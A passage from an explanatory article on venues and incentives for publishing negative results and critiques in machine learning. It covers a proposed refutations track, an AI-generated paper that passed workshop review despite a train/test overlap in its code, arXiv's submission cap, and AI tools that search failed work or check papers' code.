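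The proposal goes beyond reproducibility, because a repeatable experiment can still support the wrong conclusion. Several well-known papers predicted "model collapse", a rapid decline in quality as new models learn from text and images produced by older ones. The decline follows if each model trains only on the output of the one before. When later researchers kept real data in the mix, they found little or no decline. Reproducing the original experiments would have confirmed their results without showing that the decline depended on leaving out real data. Some of the researchers who published this critique also co-wrote the proposal, so the example comes from one side of an argument. The paper concedes that each of its anecdotes about how critics fare probably has two sides, and that it relies on anecdotes because little peer-reviewed evidence exists.

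Reviewers would judge submissions to the new track on whether they were rigorous, constructive and aimed at a central claim of an influential paper. Researchers whose work was criticised could respond during the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper, much as a journal links a correction. The model is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS set up in 2021, when it decided that such work was important and that the usual review criteria didn't suit it.

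The main tracks already accept some good critiques. A 2021 paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, won an award at NeurIPS. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time in review, since reviewers tend to be either indifferent to the work under attack or connected to it. They mention one researcher who chose TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies but still had to push back hard against uninterested reviewers. This is a single case, but it suggests that reviewers at TMLR, the first stage of MLRC, are not always receptive to such studies.

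The proposal also addresses the concern that a track for refutations would attract nit-picking and personal attacks, perhaps even organised campaigns against highly cited authors. It relies on the review criteria and the right of reply to prevent this. These should keep out the pettiest submissions, though a rigorous paper could still be motivated by a grudge against a rival.

Refutations can also be mistaken. One group initially claimed in a published critique that *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a proposed defence against images altered to fool a classifier, was not robust. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would guard against such mistakes with strict standards and possibly several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. That would probably help, but it would require more work from reviewers, and their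 argument assumes that reviewers are already in short supply.

Another problem, which the paper discusses less, is that the track's criteria give the most credit to critiques that overturn widely held beliefs, although it would also accept ordinary reproducibility checks. A researcher who spent months testing a famous result and found it correct would get little credit. If such checks went unpublished, readers would see only the failures and think famous results were less reliable than they are. MLRC's rule is better because it gives confirmations the same standing as failures.

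No conference appears to have adopted the proposal under its own name, but the NeurIPS reproducibility track comes closest. Schaeffer and colleagues released a sample submission in June 2025. It used the evidence and code from a paper on min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, to argue that the paper's central claim was unsupported. ICLR had selected that paper for a talk the same year. TMLR accepted the critique, which is now one of two winners of MLRC's Outstanding Paper Award for 2026. A refutation can therefore reach NeurIPS without a dedicated track, though this one took a year and a half. The rule about publication dates would exclude a critique of the 2022 privacy paper.

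The table sets the proposal beside the venues that exist.

| Venue | What authors submit | Who judges it | What authors gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | A negative result in machine learning, with an investigation of the cause | Workshop reviewers | A workshop paper, in some cases published in PMLR |
| MLRC 2026 | Usually a test of claims published since 2025 | TMLR's reviewers, then the MLRC committee | A TMLR paper and a presentation at NeurIPS |
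| Journal of Trial and Error | A sound study that failed, or a rejected grant application, from any discipline | Experts in the author's field | A free journal article, often with an outsider's reflection |
| Insights from Negative Results in NLP | A negative result in language research | Workshop reviewers | A workshop paper in the ACL Anthology |
| Refutations and Critiques (proposed) | A critique of influential published work | Conference reviewers, after hearing from the original authors | A conference paper linked to the original |

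### Too few submissions

New venues help only if researchers submit to them, and there are signs that many don't. The *Journal of Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning* is now inactive. On protocols.io, a website where scientists share laboratory methods, negative results reportedly made up less than 1% of the material in 2018, though this is weak evidence by itself because a site for methods is not the obvious place to look for results. The *Journal of Trial and Error* has also found authors hesitant because they worry about their reputations, lack time, and expect reviewers to be harsher on a failure. The journal tells reviewers to judge a study's quality and ignore its outcome, which may ease the last of these concerns.

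The authors' fears have some basis. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025), a consensus paper in the journal PLOS Biology, cites research showing that studies without a positive result get harsher reviews and fewer citations. It also reports a US government research institute's analysis of 215 neuroscience journals, which found that 180 did not explicitly welcome such studies and only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions, such as a higher standard of evidence.

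A lack of venues only partly explains why negative results go unpublished. The preprint server bioRxiv has a section for contradictory results, and other repositories will take almost anything, yet Curry and colleagues find that negative results are still underrepresented on these platforms. They suggest, plausibly, that researchers often lose faith in an idea before they have tested it as thoroughly as they would test a success. By then they know enough to stop but not enough to convince a reviewer. They aren't hiding anything when they abandon the idea, since the remaining experiments would take time that they could spend on a better one. For a machine learning team, those experiments might include tuning the failed method properly and repeating every run with several random seeds.

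The consensus paper came out of a May 2024 meeting to which the organisers invited about 50 researchers, funders, publishers and others, mostly from biomedicine. It describes earlier efforts against publication bias as fragmentary and largely unsuccessful, and concludes that funders, institutions and publishers have to act together. It recommends that universities give more weight to the quality of a researcher's methods, and less to journal prestige, when they decide on promotions, and that reviewers of papers and grant applications do the same. It also recommends that researchers routinely share their results, whatever they are.

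The most concrete suggestion is for funders to try a "null-results summary", a one-page report of null findings. It would be linked to a registry of projects, and reviewers of the researcher's next grant application could read it. This deals with the shortage of time better than another journal would, because a page takes an afternoon to write and a paper takes weeks. But it would miss much of machine learning research, which companies do without grants. A single page also leaves little room for the evidence that ICBINB now requires, so readers often couldn't tell whether the idea or the attempt was at fault.

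## Objections to publishing negative results, and how AI changes them

Some researchers object that a failed experiment teaches readers very little. A new method may fail because of a bug, poor settings or the wrong kind of problem, and readers often can't tell which. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same weakness. A tiny gain over the baseline may depend on one lucky setting, or on datasets that the researchers picked because the method did well on them. They call for careful experiments whether the result is positive or negative.

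They are right that a success can be as unreliable as a failure, as the fluid simulation papers showed. But they overlook that a sound experiment proves more when the method succeeds. If a new method beats a well-tuned baseline in one fair test, it can work, and someone with a similar problem has a reason to try it. If it loses that test, it may still win with a larger network or more data.

Suppose a method works with 5% of the settings that a team might reasonably choose. A team that tries ten settings at random has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all the good ones and reporting a failure. With 60 settings, the chance falls to about 5%. Sixty failures are therefore decent evidence that the method works with fewer than one in 20 of the settings in the range the team searched. Ten failures support only the much weaker conclusion that it works with fewer than about one in four.

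A single negative result is informative, however, when it contradicts a general claim. Developers made such a claim about the zero-shot forecasting models, so one careful experiment in which the models failed on cloud data counts directly against it. This may partly explain why reviewers are more receptive to negative results about established methods. Others have already made these methods work somewhere, so there are fewer possible explanations when they fail.

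A negative paper about a new method should give readers enough information to judge whether poor tuning, noise, or a bug explains the result. It should list the settings the team tried, explain how they chose them, and show that the baseline didn't get more tuning than the new method. It should also state the uncertainty. If the new method scores 0.1 points above the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6, the experiment largely rules out a gain of one point. An interval from −3 to 3.2 would leave the question open. A test on an easy problem designed to suit the method also helps, because a method that succeeds there and fails on real data probably doesn't have a simple bug.

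Karl and colleagues put more weight on code and explanation. They want code that other people can easily run, especially when the failure is surprising, since readers will first suspect a poor implementation. They want authors to analyse the cause in depth if they can, and otherwise to offer an intuition and some questions for others to pursue, or at least say whether the cause is worth pursuing. They also see little point in publishing a predictable failure unless it took immense effort to establish.

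Karl and colleagues answer three other objections more briefly. The first is that negative results would lower the quality of published research. They concede that papers with a better score probably have more impact on average than papers without one, and they don't want negative results to become the majority. The second is that authors would chase some new substitute for quality, such as fashionable topics, and the third is that conferences would favour the negative results that fit a popular story. Karl and colleagues answer that both things already happen with positive results. This is true, but negative results could still make either problem worse.

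All of these replies rely on reviewers to separate good papers from bad ones. Karl and colleagues see a limit to this. They want successful papers to mention what didn't work, but advise conferences not to give credit for it, in case researchers invent "fake failures".

### An AI-written paper at ICBINB

In 2025, ICBINB's reviewers had to judge negative results from an AI system. Three of that year's 43 submissions came from The AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues described the experiment in a 2025 technical report, and Lu and colleagues, largely the same team, discussed it again in a 2026 paper in *Nature*.

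The system proposes ideas on a given topic and checks whether they are new by searching a database of papers. It then gets a simple version of the experiment running, tunes it, runs the main tests, and finishes with ablation studies. At each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel. It repairs some that crash, and a language model chooses the most promising version to carry forward. Finally, the system writes the paper.

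For ICBINB, Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme and picked three of the roughly 40 ideas it generated. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best of the resulting papers unedited. The researchers compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and didn't measure how often it would.

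Reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and could decline to review such papers, but they didn't know which ones were. Yamada and colleagues write that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, which presumably refers to its details. Two of the three AI-generated papers scored too low for acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do with any that passed.

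The paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to add and to multiply should cope with an unfamiliar expression that uses both. The system's idea was to penalise the network during training whenever its internal representation changed sharply from one symbol to the next. In tests on artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made training worse. ICBINB asks for negative results like this one, in which a new method doesn't work, and the reviewers praised the clear account of an unexpected failure.

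When the researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This is a serious flaw, because the experiment was supposed to measure performance on new expressions. Suppose that 57% of the test items had also appeared in training and that the network got all of those right with or without the penalty. A ten-point gain on the remaining items would then raise the overall score by only 4.3 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. The penalty may well be useless, but this experiment is weak evidence of that.

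The researchers also found that one caption misinterpreted a graph and another graph contradicted the text. The system's original plan included translation and other established language tasks, but the paper contained only the arithmetic.

The description of the method was also unclear. Yamada and colleagues warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, when it applied to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake while reporting a confidence of 4, meaning "confident but not absolutely certain". A second reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence level meaning they had quite possibly not understood central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlap in their review. The third reviewer didn't reply to a request to publish theirs.

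One accepted paper is weak evidence of the system's ability. At ICBINB's 70% acceptance rate, three independent papers of average quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The two rejections are also weak evidence against the system, since the same three papers would have had a 22% chance of no more than one acceptance. AI systems have also advanced a long way since early 2025. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, papers produced with newer models already scored higher with their automated reviewer.

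The experiment is more useful as evidence about reviewing. It shows that a badly flawed negative result can pass review at a workshop that specialises in them, particularly when the worst flaw is in the code and the paper openly reports its disappointing outcome. It doesn't show that negative results are harder to review than positive ones, because the researchers submitted no positive papers for comparison. Nobody checked the code behind the human submissions in the same way either, so some of those may have been no better.

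### When papers are cheap

The AI Scientist-v2 can turn one workshop theme into dozens of ideas and several papers on each. If conferences begin to reward negative results, such a system could produce them in large numbers, since most ideas fail and a negative result doesn't have to outperform existing methods. Karl and colleagues didn't have to consider this when they wrote in 2024.

This pressure already affects arXiv, the website where researchers in machine learning, physics and other fields post papers without waiting for peer review. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone, in every subject, to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI tools have made that limit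 uncertain. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The same report lists kinds of weak paper that concern arXiv, including "thin" papers, which have a narrow scope, and "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several. Negative results are easy to write up in either form. For example, a team that tries a method on five datasets without success could write five thin papers instead of one solid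 one.

A rejected submission still counts toward an author's limit of two a month, because moderators have spent time on it. This could discourage negative results in particular, since a prolific author will probably use both submissions on successful results. But most researchers write far fewer than two papers a month, so the cap won't affect them.

The early effect on volume seems small. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions for October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month is too little data to judge the policy, but the figure suggests that many submissions come from people who submit only one or two papers a month.

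Avasthi (2026) accepts that the moderators have a hard problem but objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteers have, rather than on how much science people are doing. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from one question to the next in days. This is a fair complaint on behalf of productive researchers, and it also applies to negative results, because a fast-moving project produces more of them. But readers have limited time too, and if nobody filters the record, they have to do the moderators' work themselves.

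### Searching through failures

AI may also make recorded failures more useful. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be sensible because finding out whether someone had already tried an idea could take more work than trying it again. A language model can quickly search thousands of reports for abandoned attempts at the same approach, provided they were recorded, so the difficulty of finding failures no longer justifies leaving them unpublished.

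Lee doesn't want researchers to publish everything, and warns that a flood of careless reports could be worse than the present silence. The proposed safeguard is to sort failures into three types:

| Type | What happened | When it is worth publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A: methodological failure | The approach was flawed, for example because the sample was too small | When the mistake is common enough for a warning to help others |
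| B: substantive null result | A sound experiment found no effect | Almost always |
| C: ambiguous | Nobody can tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault | Lee sets no rule |

The first objection to negative results is, in effect, that most of them are type C. The ICBINB paper shows how hard it would be to sort them. Its reviewers treated it as type B, and only inspecting the code revealed that it was type A or C. A database that relied on authors' own labels would contain many such mistakes, and a language model searching it would repeat them.

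Lee proposes two experiments but has run neither. In the first, language models would read the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, because they learned from a literature full of successes. The second would test whether the models predict better after reading about related failures, and whether sorting the failures by type helps further. Both would work better with trials that finished after the models' training, since a model may otherwise have read the outcome. Lee cites some encouraging evidence from chemistry, where researchers improved a model's predictions by training it on failed reactions. But records of failed machine learning projects are usually less standardized than records of failed reactions.

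Easier searching also doesn't solve the problem for authors. Curry and colleagues suggested that researchers often abandon an idea before testing it well enough to convince a reviewer. AI could help with this testing, a use that Lee doesn't discuss. The AI Scientist-v2 already does the tuning and repeated runs that such researchers skip. Researchers who have lost interest in an idea could have an agent finish those runs, and then check the result themselves before publishing it.

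In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) is more concerned with what happens if failures remain unpublished. AI systems that propose and test hypotheses learn from the published literature, so publication bias becomes a flaw in their training data. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. A large study by many laboratories found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieved only the earlier, positive papers could recommend new treatments based on it without fabricating anything.

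*Dead Science Walking* is a position paper and tested no AI system. It measures the bias in a field by subtracting the share of published hypotheses that hold up from the share that the literature presents as successful. For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% as the share presented as successful and 36% as the share that held up, based on a study that tried to replicate 100 experiments, which leaves a gap of 0.56. The paper gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, but no estimate for machine learning.

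Chauhan then supposes that an AI system exaggerates the bias by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it summarises them and 1.2 when it evaluates the results. Multiplying these gives 2.18, the paper's headline figure. This figure illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because the three factors were informed by research on related biases and nobody has measured them in such a system. The definition also requires each factor to be at least one, so the formula cannot show a system reducing the bias, even if the system deliberately looks for failed replications.

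Some of the research that Chauhan cites is more persuasive. In one study, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, and none mentioned the retraction or concerns. A database of failures won't help if the AI systems that use it miss the failures too. Chauhan proposes scoring AI systems on whether they identify retractions, and asking developers to disclose how much of their data is null results.

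### Checking papers automatically

If AI increases the number of weak papers, it might also help to catch them. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Lu and colleagues tested their own automated reviewer against ICLR's decisions on 2025 papers. Its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, but they were much more likely to reject good papers. The automated reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, compared with 17% for the humans in the NeurIPS experiment, so it would do little to keep out a large number of weak papers.

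Looking for specific faults in the code may be a better use of AI. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this, built from complaints on GitHub, where many researchers publish their code. People who can't get a paper's code to work often report the problem there. Of 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2024 and at ICLR in 2026, 1,149 had at least one relevant complaint, with 7,553 such complaints in total.

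The researchers gave AI agents each paper and its code but hid the complaints. The agents had no internet access and couldn't run the code. They had to predict what would go wrong for someone trying to reproduce the paper, listing the most likely problems first. A language model then compared the first ten predictions with the real complaints, and counted a match as exact if the prediction identified the same problem and the same trigger.

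The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, predicted something related to at least one real complaint for 89.7% of the 280 ICLR papers, and exactly matched at least one for 59.7%. But it exactly matched only 25.4% of all the complaints. Each run cost $1.26 on average, so a conference could check all 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 for under $7,000, if they all came with code.

False alarms seem to be uncommon, although they are harder to measure. The team showed the agents corrected code for 150 complaints that developers had since addressed, and GPT-5.5 still reported the old problem for 3.5% of the papers. This test doesn't count false alarms about other problems, so Li and colleagues also looked at 89 papers where the agent's top prediction didn't match the only complaint on record. They found concrete evidence of a plausible problem in all 89, which suggests that users report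 only some of the faults.

The high scores call for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-5.5 graded its own output. Second, every paper in the test had at least one known problem, so the results can't show whether an agent can tell a sound paper from a faulty one. An editor would need to know that before rejecting a paper on an agent's advice. Li and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide where a person should look first.

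An agent like this could be particularly helpful with negative results, because it addresses the suspicion that faulty code caused them. But the agents did best with problems visible in the files, such as missing data or settings that differ from the paper's. They did worse when the code ran to the end and produced a wrong number, which can easily happen when the test set is full of training examples. Checking for these duplicates takes a few lines of code, so ICBINB could ask authors to do it before they submit.
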